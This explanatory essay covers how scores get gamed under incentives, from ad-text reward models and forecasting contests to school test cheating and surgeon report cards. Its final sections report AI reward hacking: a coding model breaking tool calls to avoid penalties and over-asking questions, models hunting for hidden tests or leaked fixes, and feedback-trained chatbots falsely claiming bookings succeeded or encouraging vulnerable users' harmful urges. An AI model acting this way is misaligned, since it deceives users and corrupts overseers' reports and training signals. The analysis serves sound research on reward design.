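Meta reduced assignment bias in the training data for AdLlama, a language model that writes ad text, and then tested the model in a randomized experiment. Advertisers on Facebook can ask a language model to suggest variations of their text, and choose up to five versions to run. The first models learned by imitating examples. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained AdLlama on how often people had clicked on earlier ads.

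Raw click rates would have been misleading, because they also depend on the picture, the product and the audience. The researchers therefore used ads with several versions of the text, all written by advertisers, and paired versions that had the same image, title and targeting rules, so that only the text differed. They collected about 7 million pairs, with at least 2,000 views of each version, and trained a reward model to predict which text had the higher click rate. A model trained to predict click rates directly was worse at ranking similar texts.

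The two texts in a pair may be shown to different kinds of people. The advertiser sets the same targeting rules for both, but Meta's software decides who within that audience sees each one, and it favours whichever seems to be working. Suppose two texts are equally good, and some people click on 5% of ads while the rest click on 1%. If the frequent clickers make up 60% of one text's viewers and 40% of the other's, the click rates will be 3.4% and 2.6%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference within a pair directly to the text, which would be safe only if the software had shown the two texts at random.

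Noise is also a problem in the smaller pairs. With 2,000 views of each text and a click rate of about 3%, the difference between two rates has a standard error of about 0.54 points. A text whose true click rate is 0.2 points higher will have the lower observed rate about 36% of the time. This may partly explain why the reward model picked the winner in only 57% of new pairs. As with single edits, training could still work because it combined millions of weak comparisons.

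The company then ran an A/B test for ten weeks, from February to April 2024, with 34,849 American advertisers. It randomly gave 17,217 of them AdLlama and the rest the latest imitation model. For each advertiser, the researchers counted clicks and views on all new ads in Facebook's mobile feed that sought a direct response, such as a click or purchase. They included ads for which the advertiser had ignored the AI's suggestions. If they had compared only the AI-written texts, the result would also have depended on which suggestions advertisers chose to use.

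After adjusting for each advertiser's earlier click rate, budget, industry and other characteristics, the researchers found that AdLlama raised click rates by 6.7% (p = 0.0296), from about 3.1% to 3.3%. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the test is good evidence of an improvement but leaves its size uncertain. The unadjusted rates were 3.04% and 3.44%, a gap of 13%. Random assignment makes both comparisons fair on average, but they may differ partly because the largest advertisers, who count most in both figures, happened not to be evenly matched. The adjusted figure is the better guide because adjusting for the baseline removes some of that chance difference.

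The gain may not come entirely from better writing. Advertisers with AdLlama created 18.5% more text variations, though no more ads, which gave Meta's software more versions to choose from. The test measures the combined effect of better writing and more variations, which is what an advertiser needs to know when deciding whether to use the tool. But Facebook ads also compete for attention. If some of the extra clicks came at the expense of advertisers in the other group, giving AdLlama to everyone would raise click rates by less than it did in the test.

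*RELATE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Baidu. Its reward comes partly from a model that uses the user's search and the ad's details and text to predict how often people will click on the ad and then take the action the advertiser wants. The paper reports that after deployment this rate was 9.19% higher than under the previous system. Such predictions can confuse the effect of an ad's text with the effect of who is advertising, a risk that Meta's pairs reduce. If popular retailers often advertise free delivery, the predictor may attribute the effect of their popularity to the phrase and reward it in everyone's ads. If the predictor only overrated popular retailers, regardless of what their ads said, the baseline for each prompt would remove the error.

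### People and bots on the same questions

Forecasting allows a cleaner comparison because many people and AI systems can answer the same question without affecting what happens. An unusually hard question is then hard for everyone. *Beyond Brier*, a paper on scoring forecasts, points out that subtracting a baseline for each question can change the rankings only if forecasters answered different questions.

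The forecasting platform Metaculus uses this design in FutureEval, a regular contest between professional forecasters and AI bots. In spring 2026, ten professionals answered 99 of the bots' 297 questions, on subjects such as how many cars Tesla would deliver. The organisers hid the professionals' forecasts so the bots couldn't copy them. They chose the ten bots for the main comparison by their results on the other questions, so any lucky guesses that helped a bot get selected couldn't also raise its score in the comparison. They then combined each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and compared the teams question by question. The professionals led by 1.25 points per question, down from 20.03 a year earlier.

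*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a lead of only 0.26 points in the summer contest. This is a statistical tie (p = 0.935), but it doesn't prove that the teams are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the professionals could be about 6 points better or worse. In the spring contest, the gap between the teams varied across questions with a standard deviation of about 18 points. With that much variation, measuring the lead to within 1 point would take more than 1,200 questions.

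The result also depends on which bots are chosen. A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind the professionals, while a team of the ten best was almost level with them. Wilson also ranked people and bots individually, and the top four were all professionals. The near-tie between two teams of ten therefore doesn't mean that a typical bot forecasts as well as a professional.

Giving everyone the same questions removes differences in difficulty, but the result still depends on which questions the organisers choose. In spring, the bots were 2.51 points behind on yes-or-no questions and 5.02 behind on multiple-choice questions, but 3.47 ahead on numerical questions. Metaculus warns that these samples are small. If the pattern is real, a contest split equally between yes-or-no and numerical questions would have put the bots about half a point ahead.

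A fair comparison also requires forecasters to have similar information. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* concludes from a separate benchmark that AI has probably caught up with the best human forecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison, partly because an AI that relies on market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves, even if the market is overreacting to news. Such an AI may score well mainly because other people's forecasts were good. If everyone answered the same questions, subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score would not change the AI's rank, so a fairer test would have to control what information each forecaster can see.

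## What schools and hospitals did when scores carried stakes

Since the 1990s, many American schools and hospitals have tied jobs, money or reputations to scores. Their experience tests Campbell's prediction that measures become less reliable when rewards depend on them. Some people improved their work, while others found ways to raise their scores without improving it.

### The threat of dismissal in Washington

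In 2009–10 the public schools of Washington, DC introduced IMPACT, which gives each teacher a score from 100 to 400. For reading and maths teachers in grades 4 to 8, half of the score came from their individual value-added scores and 35% from classroom observations. Most other teachers had no value-added score, so observations made up 75% of their total. The district dismissed teachers who scored below 175 and gave those between 175 and 249 a year to reach 250. Teachers who scored 350 or more earned a bonus of up to $25,000, and those who did so two years in a row received a permanent pay rise of up to $27,000 a year.

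*Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance* (Dee and Wyckoff, 2013) compared teachers who scored just below 250 with teachers who scored just above it. The score is noisy enough that a difference of a point or two is mostly luck, so the two groups should be alike except that the lower-scoring group faced dismissal.

The threat of dismissal had no clear effect in the first year. In the summer of 2011, the district for the first time dismissed teachers with two low ratings in a row. Teachers who had just received their first low rating then became about 11 percentage points more likely to leave voluntarily than those just above the cutoff, about 20% of whom left. Those who stayed scored 12.6 points higher the next year than they otherwise would have. That is 0.27 standard deviations of teachers' scores, enough to move someone from the 10th percentile to the 15th. Teachers just above 350,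 who were close to earning a permanent raise, gained 10.9 points, but this estimate shrank and lost significance when Dee and Wyckoff used only teachers close to 350.

Some evidence suggests that the threatened teachers' higher IMPACT scores reflect better teaching and not just leniency from principals, who knew which teachers were at risk. Part of the gains came from value-added, which principals don't rate, and visiting observers raised their ratings about as much as principals did. Test-security firms found serious violations in at most a dozen classrooms a year, and excluding those classrooms didn't change the results. The evidence is weaker for the highly rated teachers, whose gains came from the parts of the score that people rate and not from value-added.

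Some of the threatened teachers' gain may also reflect which teachers stayed. Those who expected a better year had more reason to stay, though Dee and Wyckoff doubt that many could predict this. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), a federal service that reviews education research, decided that the working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to check who had left and whether the groups started out alike. Dee and Wyckoff published a journal version in 2015.

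Bonuses without a threat of dismissal have a worse record. Dee and Wyckoff describe an experiment in Nashville that offered maths teachers up to $15,000 for meeting ambitious test targets and had no detectable effect on pupils' scores. A New York scheme worth up to $3,000 per teacher may have lowered scores.

### Reforms in 44 states

Between 2012 and 2017, 44 states introduced new systems for evaluating teachers. *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale* (Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues, 2023) used the different starting dates to compare test scores in states with and without the new systems. The estimated average effect was close to zero, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out gains above 0.015 standard deviations in maths and 0.009 in English. High-school graduation and college enrolment did not noticeably change either.

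Earlier simulations predicted that dismissing 10 to 20% of new teachers based on their value-added scores would raise achievement by 0.01 to 0.02 standard deviations. The English result rules out that range, but the maths result rules out only its upper half.

Most districts, however, did not do what the simulations assumed. They rated fewer than 1% of teachers unsatisfactory and seldom dismissed anyone for poor performance. States that linked ratings to pay often offered only a few hundred to a thousand dollars, and set requirements so low that most teachers qualified. The study is therefore weak evidence against acting on scores, though it does provide good evidence that a national campaign for tougher evaluation doesn't by itself make districts act on them.

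According to The Hechinger Report, pupils' results improved in about six states and fell in about six others. Some spread would appear by chance even if the reforms had the same effect everywhere, so the six states that improved aren't necessarily models to copy. Bleiberg and colleagues counted how many of ten recommended features, such as annual evaluations, each state required, and found no sign that states with more of them did better.

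### Which parts of a score people can change

People can raise a value-added score without better work by changing the outcome, the baseline or the list of cases that count.

In a hypothetical class of 20 pupils, four weak pupils have baselines of 40 points and the other 16 have baselines of 60. Two of the stronger pupils score 10 points above their baseline, two score 10 points below, and everyone else scores exactly at baseline. The raw average is 56 and the value-added score is 0. The table shows the effects of four tricks.

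| Trick | Change in raw average | Change in value-added score |
|---|---|---|
| Add 5 points to every pupil's test by altering answers | +5 | +5 |
| Keep the four weak pupils out of the test | +4 | 0 |
| Keep out the two pupils who are 10 points below baseline | +0.7 | +1.1 |
| Make every pupil's baseline 3 points too low | 0 | +3 |

Adjustment defeats only the second trick. It makes the third more rewarding, and the fourth works only because there is a baseline to lower.

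### Altered answer sheets

*Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) looked for teachers and administrators in Chicago who had tampered with tests. It checked every answer pupils gave in more than 35,000 elementary classes between 1993 and 1999 for two signs of cheating.

One sign is a large gain that doesn't last, because a pupil whose answers someone else corrected hasn't learned anything. If a class's gain ranks at fraction r among all classes this year, and the same pupils' gain ranks at fraction q next year, then

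fluctuation = r² + (1 − q)²

A class that ranks at the 95th percentile one year and the 10th the next gets 0.95² + (1 − 0.10)², or about 1.71, compared with 0.5 for a class at the 50th percentile both years.

The other sign is a strange pattern of answers, such as many pupils giving the same answers to a run of questions, or getting hard questions right while missing easy ones.

Either sign can have an innocent cause, but in ordinary classes the two are almost unrelated. Out of 1,000 classes, 50 will be in the top 5% for strange answers, and by chance two or three of those should also be in the top 5% for fluctuation. If 13 or 14 are in both groups, about 11 of the 1,000 classes probably cheated. With these cut-offs, Jacob and Levitt estimated that 1.1% of classes cheated on any one test. Each year, 4 to 5% of classes cheated on at least one of the four tests.

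In 2002 Chicago allowed the method to be checked by retesting more than 100 classes under supervision, a few weeks after the official test. The table shows average gains since the previous year.

| Classes | Reading, official test | Reading, retest | Maths, official test | Maths, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gains and strange answers | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Large gains and normal answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |

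The classes suspected of cheating lost most of their advantage over the average Chicago class, which had gained 14.3 points in reading and 16.9 in maths. The classes with normal answers kept nearly all of their advantage, so the method could separate good teaching from tampering.

The method also missed a lot of cheating. When Jacob and Levitt simulated cheating in their own data by changing three answers for a quarter of a class, the method caught it only 4% of the time. When they changed six answers for half the class, it caught the cheating less than 60% of the time. The estimate of 4 to 5% is therefore a minimum.

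Higher stakes led to more cheating in Chicago's schools. In 1996 the city began putting schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and it soon began holding back pupils who failed the tests. Each policy raised the cheating rate by roughly 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points in classes well below average, compared with an overall rate of 1.1%. The rate did not change significantly in above-average classes, where the policies posed little threat.

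Adjusting for prior scores doesn't remove this kind of gaming, and it makes the next teacher look less effective. Reading scores in the suspect classes were about 16 points too high. If each extra point on last year's test raises this year's baseline by 0.7 points, the next teacher's baseline is about 11 points too high, which is most of a normal year's gain.

In Atlanta, cheating spread through much of a school system. State investigators started by analyzing erasures on the 2009 tests. Education Week (2011) reports that they focused on schools where so many answers had changed from wrong to right that it was virtually impossible for chance to be the cause. They confirmed cheating in 44 of the 56 schools they examined and named 178 educators, including 38 principals, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2011). One teacher said she had cheated because she feared retaliation. The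 Atlanta Journal-Constitution later reported that 7,064 pupils had probably had their answers changed. A jury convicted 11 former educators of racketeering in 2015.

In response, the district planned to investigate any school whose scores rose much more than expected. But excellent teaching also produces unexpectedly large rises, and the Chicago retests show why investigators need a second sign of cheating before they accuse anyone.

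### Keeping weak pupils out of the count

In the 1990s Texas rated schools by the share of pupils who passed its tests, overall and within ethnic and low-income groups. Schools could exempt some pupils, for instance by placing them in special education. Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, tested whether exemptions rose most in the groups where they would help a school's rating. They found that this happened to a moderate degree.

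David Figlio studied 41,803 incidents at 504 Florida schools in which the school suspended two pupils, so he could compare punishments for the same event. Education Week's *Suspensions Kept Fla. Low Scorers Out of Tests, Study Says* (2006) reports that schools suspended the lower-achieving pupils for an average of 2.35 days and the higher-achieving ones for 1.91. The gap widened substantially around test time, and only in grades where the test had high stakes. Weaker pupils may have worse disciplinary records, which might explain a constant gap but would be much less likely to explain why it widened at those times and in those grades. Jay Greene, another researcher on Florida's schools, told Education Week that the study was valid but the effects relatively small.

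A state official replied that the trick had stopped working in 2002, when Florida began to reward improvement instead of overall performance. The earlier table suggests that she was only partly right, because a school no longer gains by removing weak pupils but still gains by removing pupils who are having a bad year. Teachers usually know by spring who those pupils are, but this third trick is still harder to carry out than the second, because a school can identify weak pupils from last year's results alone.

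### Pupils near the pass mark

A pass-rate system with a pass mark of 50 gives a teacher no credit for raising one pupil's score from 30 to 40, but full credit for raising another's from 48 to 51. Neal and Schanzenbach (2010), in *Left Behind by Design*, tested whether this incentive affected which pupils learned more in Chicago after its 1996 reforms and after the federal No Child Left Behind law took effect in 2002. They compared pupils tested after each reform with pupils tested before it who had started at similar levels.

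Reading and maths scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range but not for the weakest. Teaching therefore improved for many children, and the pass mark influenced which ones. Similarly, Jacob and Levitt found that cheating teachers most often altered answers for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally.

An average value-added score removes this incentive, because a ten-point gain counts the same for any pupil. But a district can reintroduce cut-offs when it turns scores into ratings. In Washington, Dee and Wyckoff found some evidence that the threat worked best on teachers only a few points short of 250.

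### Surgeons and high-risk patients

New York began publishing risk-adjusted death rates for heart-bypass surgery around 1990, and Pennsylvania followed. Adjustment should remove the incentive to avoid sick patients, but only if the recorded data show how sick those patients are.

Suppose the state's model gives each of a surgeon's 100 patients a 3% chance of dying. The surgeon can see that ten of them are frail in ways the forms don't capture. Their actual risk is 10%, while the other 90 patients' is 2.2%. If she operates on everyone, about three patients die, as predicted. If she turns the ten away, the model predicts 2.7 deaths but about two occur. Her ratio of actual to expected deaths falls from about 1 to 0.73, though she is no better at surgery.

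*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) tested for this using Medicare records from 1987 to 1994. It measured patients' sickness by their hospital spending in the year before treatment, which the surgeon could not influence. After the report cards appeared, bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania shifted toward healthier patients, relative to heart-attack patients in general and to the trend in other states. One benefit was that sicker patients became more likely to go to hospitals suited to difficult cases. Overall, though, costs rose and health outcomes got worse, especially for sicker patients.

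In a survey of Pennsylvania doctors by Schneider and Epstein (1996), 59% of cardiologists said it had become harder to find surgeons for severely ill patients, and 63% of surgeons said they were less willing to operate on them.

The evidence from New York alone is more favourable. Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) found that deaths within 30 days of bypass surgery fell by 33% among the state's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19% nationally. The share of New Yorkers who went out of state for surgery fell slightly, and elderly heart-attack patients became more likely to have a bypass, so surgeons don't seem to have turned patients away in large numbers.

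These findings are compatible. Peterson and colleagues' death rates cover only people who had surgery, and the rates can fall because surgeons improve or because they operate on healthier patients. Dranove and colleagues also followed heart-attack patients who had no surgery, so their results include any harm to people surgeons refused. Their study is the better guide to whether the report cards helped patients as a whole, but it combines two states and covers only the first few years.

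### Patients who are sicker on paper

A hospital can also raise its score by recording more risk factors. Green and Wintfeld (1995), in *Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons*, found that the share of New York bypass patients with recorded chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% to 17.4% between 1989 and 1991, and the share with recorded heart failure rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. Patients' health can hardly have changed that much in two years. Green and Wintfeld calculated that changes in recording could explain 41% of the fall in the state's risk-adjusted death rate.

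Some of the improvement was real. Hannan and colleagues (1994) reported that the unadjusted death rate fell from 3.52% in 1989 to 2.78% in 1992, while the adjusted rate fell from 4.17% to 2.45%. More than half of the adjusted improvement came from a higher expected number of deaths. Surgeons may have been taking sicker patients, keeping fuller records or exaggerating their patients' risks, and the totals aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

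Since 2012, Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program has cut payments to hospitals where too many patients return within 30 days. Readmissions fell after Congress created the programme in 2010, and many people credited the penalties. Ody, Msall and colleagues (2019) pointed out that, at about the same time, a new standard for electronic claims had let hospitals list more diagnoses per patient. Longer lists made patients look sicker, which lowered risk-adjusted readmission rates even if no hospital meant to manipulate them. Accounting for this removed 48% of the apparent improvement. After a further correction for different starting levels, the conditions that carried penalties had improved no more than the comparison groups. They concluded that the programme had either no effect or a similar effect on all patients.

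Gupta (2021), in *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals*, reached a more favourable conclusion by comparing hospitals with stronger and weaker incentives to avoid a penalty. The new claims standard applied to every hospital, so it should distort this comparison less. Gupta attributed about two-thirds of the fall in readmissions to the penalties, and about half of the hospitals' response to the penalties to better care. Much of the rest came from hospitals admitting fewer returning patients. Those turned away may be just as ill but don't count as readmissions, so this changes the recorded outcome rather than the baseline.

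Schools have a slower way to influence their baselines. Starting in 1996, North Carolina paid bonuses to a school's whole staff if pupils' growth beat a target based on their earlier scores. An outstanding year in fourth grade raised the target for fifth grade, so a principal who would still have those pupils had a reason to limit fourth-grade gains. Doing so required no falsification, and the incentive existed only because the target adjusted for prior scores.

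### Paying teachers by percentile

Barlevy and Neal's pay-for-percentile scheme addresses several of these problems by ranking each pupil against others with the same earlier scores and similar classmates. A teacher's index is the average percentage of the comparison group that her pupils outscore at the end of the year. If her four pupils outscore 60%, 45%, 70% and 55% of their groups, her index is 57.5. At $100 a point she earns $5,750, compared with $5,000 for a teacher whose pupils finish in the middle of their groups.

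There is no pass mark, so a teacher can gain by helping any pupil who has close rivals, including the weakest. Using only ranks also avoids the kind of scaling problem Tennessee had with its national norms. In Barlevy and Neal's model, the right prize leads teachers to put the best amount of effort into every pupil if each contest is fair.

Comparing pupils fairly is hard because those with the same earlier scores may differ in ways the records miss, which can bias the comparison. Schools can still gain by altering answer sheets or excluding pupils who are about to do badly. A school that keeps the same children for several years can also benefit from low early scores, because its pupils are later compared with weaker ones. Teachers might agree to work less hard, though this is difficult in large contests between distant schools.

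Two field experiments give mixed support for pay for percentile. In 216 schools in western China, Loyalka, Sylvia and colleagues (2019) found that it raised achievement more than bonuses based on class averages or average gains, and that pupils at all levels benefited. In Tanzania, Mbiti, Romero and Schipper (2023) found that simple bonuses for each skill a pupil mastered worked at least as well as pay for percentile. These bonuses are easier to explain, which may matter as much as a scheme's theoretical properties when teachers have to decide what to do differently.

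### Formulas that teachers could not check

Two court cases tested whether officials could use scores that teachers couldn't verify. Sheri Lederman, a fourth-grade teacher on Long Island, scored 14 out of 20 for her pupils' growth one year and 1 out of 20 the next, although a similar share met the state's standards in both years. In *Lederman v. King* (2016), a New York judge set aside the second score as arbitrary and capricious, partly because the state could not explain the drop. Big swings aren't unusual in one-year scores, as the Florida rankings showed.

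Houston's school district used value-added scores in decisions to dismiss teachers. The scores came from a later version of Sanders's Tennessee system, which a private company ran and treated as a trade secret, and teachers could not get the data and code needed to recalculate their scores. Individual mistakes were also hard to fix, because the model estimates teachers' scores together and correcting one could change others. Teachers sued, and in 2017 a federal judge rejected their argument that using the scores was irrational but ruled that they could go to trial over whether the secrecy denied them due process. The district settled that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on value-added scores they could not verify.

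Keeping the formula secret makes some gaming harder, but it would not have stopped the cheating in Chicago or Atlanta, where staff needed to know only that higher test scores were better.

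## How trained models exploit outcome rewards

A model can learn to game its score by trial and error during training, whereas teachers and surgeons who gamed theirs had to think of the trick first. The makers of the code editor Cursor have described two such cases in models in detail.

### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor's coding model, Composer, learns partly from developers' reactions to its work. According to Jackson and colleagues, each training cycle uses billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from real sessions and takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version in training. This largely avoids the bias of learning from another model's logs.

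Real users provide feedback only in the last stage of training. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano explains that people won't use a bad model, so they won't give it any feedback. Composer therefore has to become good in simulated coding sessions first. Training on user feedback seems to help, since developers in the A/B test of Composer 1.5 kept more edits and sent fewer dissatisfied messages.

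Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in July that Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had acquired Cursor, and Bonifacic's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported in November that the product is now called Grok Build. Cursor and SpaceXAI also trained Grok 4.5, a more general model, on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how developers work with coding tools.

Composer's first exploit involved tool calls, the commands it issues to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. Composer began to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

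The other exploit was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write. It began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but the reward gave Composer no reason to stop asking, and its rate of editing would have fallen steeply if Cursor hadn't intervened. Cursor noticed the change through monitoring and modified the reward.

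### What a missing outcome is worth

Suppose a success earns +1 and a failure −1, and Composer has a 30% chance of succeeding at a hard task. An attempt therefore earns 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average. If Composer makes a broken call instead, the case is discarded and adds nothing to the training update, so it counts as 0, which is 0.4 higher than the average for an honest attempt.

Whether a baseline removes this incentive depends on what the baseline represents. Suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and the easy ones have a 90% chance of success. An attempt at an easy task is worth +0.8, so the average over the batch is +0.2. The table shows the average residual under each kind of baseline.

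| Baseline | Attempt at an easy task | Attempt at a hard task | Discarded case |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +0.8 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Average of the whole batch | +0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Average for tasks of that difficulty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Using the batch average as the baseline makes the problem worse, because it judges hard tasks partly against easy ones. A separate baseline for each level of difficulty removes the incentive on average. But with real users, the trainer has to predict this baseline, because each request gets only one attempt.

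Training can make broken calls more likely without ever rewarding them. When the baseline is the batch average, each update makes ordinary attempts at hard tasks a little less likely. The probabilities of all possible responses add up to 1, so other responses, including broken calls, become more likely.

Even with a separate baseline for each difficulty level, the model has an incentive to break its calls if it predicts its own success more accurately than the baseline does. Suppose half the hard tasks have a 50% chance of success and half have a 10% chance, and only the model can tell them apart. Attempts are worth 0 and −0.8 on average, while the baseline is −0.4 for both, so the average residuals are +0.4 and −0.4. The model gains by breaking its calls on the 10% tasks. The recorded success rate on hard tasks then rises from 30% to 50%, though the model is no better at coding. Schools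 and surgeons gained in the same way by leaving out pupils and patients who were likely to fall short of their baselines.

The problem can get worse each time the company recalculates the baseline from the cases that remain. Suppose hard tasks have chances of success spread evenly between 0 and 60%. The average is 30%, so the model drops every task below that. The average of the rest is 45%, so it drops the tasks below 45% too, and in the next round those below 52.5%. The recorded success rate approaches 60% while the model attempts fewer and fewer tasks. A real model would stop earlier, because it can't predict its own success perfectly.

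A model can also learn during an attempt that it is less likely to succeed than it seemed at the start. If its chance of success drops from 30% to 5% halfway through, the expected reward for carrying on is −0.9, which is 0.5 below the baseline. If trainers discard attempts that exceed a length limit, the model can avoid the penalty for a failing attempt by exceeding the limit. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites a team that discarded such attempts and found that the model's outputs grew too quickly, as we would expect from this incentive. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from discarding long attempts, and it kept them in training.

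Counting a broken call as a failure is a much more reliable fix. The call then scores −1, while an honest attempt with a chance p of success scores 2p − 1 on average, which is higher whenever p is above zero. The baseline no longer affects which scores higher, because the trainer subtracts it from both.

For the same reason, a baseline can't fix Composer's excess of questions, and Cursor didn't discard those cases. If a question earns 0 and a risky edit earns −0.4 on average, the question stays 0.4 ahead whatever baseline the trainer subtracts from both. Cursor had used this arithmetic deliberately in Tab, where a reward of 0 for silence taught the model to hold back unpromising suggestions, but nobody had intended Composer's reward to discourage editing.

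Avoiding hard work can also improve the figures a company reports. In the running example, developers keep 90% of edits on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones, or 70% overall if the two are equally common. If the assistant replaced about one in seven of its hard edits with a question, the share of edits kept would rise to 71.6%, a relative gain of about 2.3%, the same as in Cursor's A/B test. Needless questions would probably annoy developers, so the fall in dissatisfied messages is some evidence against this explanation of Cursor's result. Still, a keep rate is hard to interpret without the number of edits attempted.

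### Whether users expose the cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that training on real use gives a model more to exploit, since every step between a developer's reaction and the reward is a possible weak point. But they argue that cheating is harder to get away with than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want their work done, so each attempted exploit "essentially becomes a bug report".

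There is good evidence that simulations teach models to cheat. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave leading coding models unfamiliar problems in an environment designed to keep the answers from leaking. Nearly every model still looked for them. Some searched the project's history for the official fix, and some searched the file system for hidden tests or a newer copy of the code. Gui attributes this behavior to earlier training in environments where the answers did leak.

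These attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems, where a shortcut gains the most. With rewards of +1 and −1, looking up the answer earns an average of 1.4 more than an honest attempt with a 30% chance of success, but only 0.2 more than one with a 90% chance. Cursor's argument is sound for this kind of shortcut, which should rarely work in real use because a developer's new bug has no official fix to find.

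However, users don't seem to have exposed either of Composer's exploits. Monitoring revealed that Composer was asking too many questions. When it broke a tool call, the developer may well have been annoyed, but a complaint corrects a model only if it reaches the training data as a negative signal, and Cursor was discarding those cases.

Monitoring also catches exploits in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and had the model rebuild it. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover deleted code. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct part of a software library. Cursor found both exploits with AI monitoring tools, without help from users. The advantage of real use is therefore smaller than Jackson and colleagues suggest.

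Their argument also assumes that users will notice an exploit and object to it. If users don't notice it, or if they like it, their reactions will reinforce it.

### Users who reward the exploit

Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), before training on real reactions had become common. They repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, to produce responses that earned a thumbs-up from a second AI model playing the user.

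In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip but the booking tool returned an error, which the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often said the booking had succeeded, or questioned whether the user really wanted to go.

In another setting, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as using drugs. Most rewarded sensible advice, but some rewarded encouragement to act on the urge. Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

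Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and encouragement earns 1 point more than sensible advice from them and 1 point less from everyone else. A model that encouraged everyone would lose 0.96 points per conversation on average, so training wouldn't favour that. A model that encouraged only the susceptible users would gain 0.02 points, and an A/B test of average ratings would count this as an improvement. The rarity of these users would slow the learning but not reverse it. Giving each type of user a separate baseline wouldn't help, because it would leave the 1-point difference between the two answers unchanged.

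Standard benchmarks for flattery and toxic language did not detect the therapy model's harmful behaviour. When 2% of users were susceptible, the model scored no worse than the original. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour.

Williams and colleagues also had another AI model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but in the booking task the assistant switched to another form of deception. It stopped lying about bookings and more often steered users away from making them, which the filter was less likely to catch. The model receives no penalty for a harmful conversation that is removed, just as it receives none for a broken tool call that is discarded. The researchers also tried using the removed conversations as negative examples, but no version of the filter was clearly best.

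The experiment shows what training does when some users are susceptible, but it doesn't measure how common such users are. Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made some users reward harmful answers, and they call one of their other settings unrealistic. Larger models, with up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful, so the results aren't limited to one small model.

Companies soon had evidence from real users. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered people, and Meta reported a milder exploit in its own chatbot in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a separate model to predict whether a user would respond to a message with a heart, which users did for only about 0.1% of messages. They used the predicted chance of a heart as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.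 They then compared three versions of the chatbot in an A/B test with about a million prompts each. The helpfulness score in the table comes from a model trained on expert ratings.

| | No reward for hearts | Small weight on hearts | Larger weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

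People often give a heart as they leave, and messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to receive one. After training, the chatbot said goodbye more often and asked roughly half as many follow-up questions. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even when the user was still typing.

The goodbyes explain little of the gain. If they still drew hearts at twice the average rate, the extra goodbyes would have raised the overall rate of hearts by only about 2%, but it rose by 28%. Han and colleagues found that the main change was a more cheerful tone, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship advice and companionship. Some users may have wanted a warmer chatbot, but the fall in helpfulness suggests that others got friendlier but worse answers.

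The 9.7% gain is also less certain than it looks. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to versions but calculated the margin of error as if every prompt were independent. If accounting for users who sent several prompts made that margin 50% larger, the 9.7% gain would no longer be statistically significant, though the 28% gain still would be.

This failure is different from forecast bias. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly on hearts, the predicted heart rate correlated at 0.95 with the actual change in A/B tests. The predictor also correctly forecast that the new versions would earn more hearts. A value-added score for hearts could pass every test based on random assignment and still reward a chatbot that ends conversations too soon. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when a response is also helpful, which would allow a goodbye at the end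 of a conversation but not in the middle.

### When an early loss lowers the next baseline

In a long conversation, a model can influence the baselines for its later responses. Suppose a company rates the state of a user's project from 0 to 100 after each turn and scores each response by the change in that rating. One assistant takes the project from 60 to 50 and then to 70, while another takes it from 60 to 65 and then to 70.

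| | First turn | Second turn | Whole conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 50, 70 | −10 | +20 | +10 |
| 60, 65, 70 | +5 | +5 | +10 |

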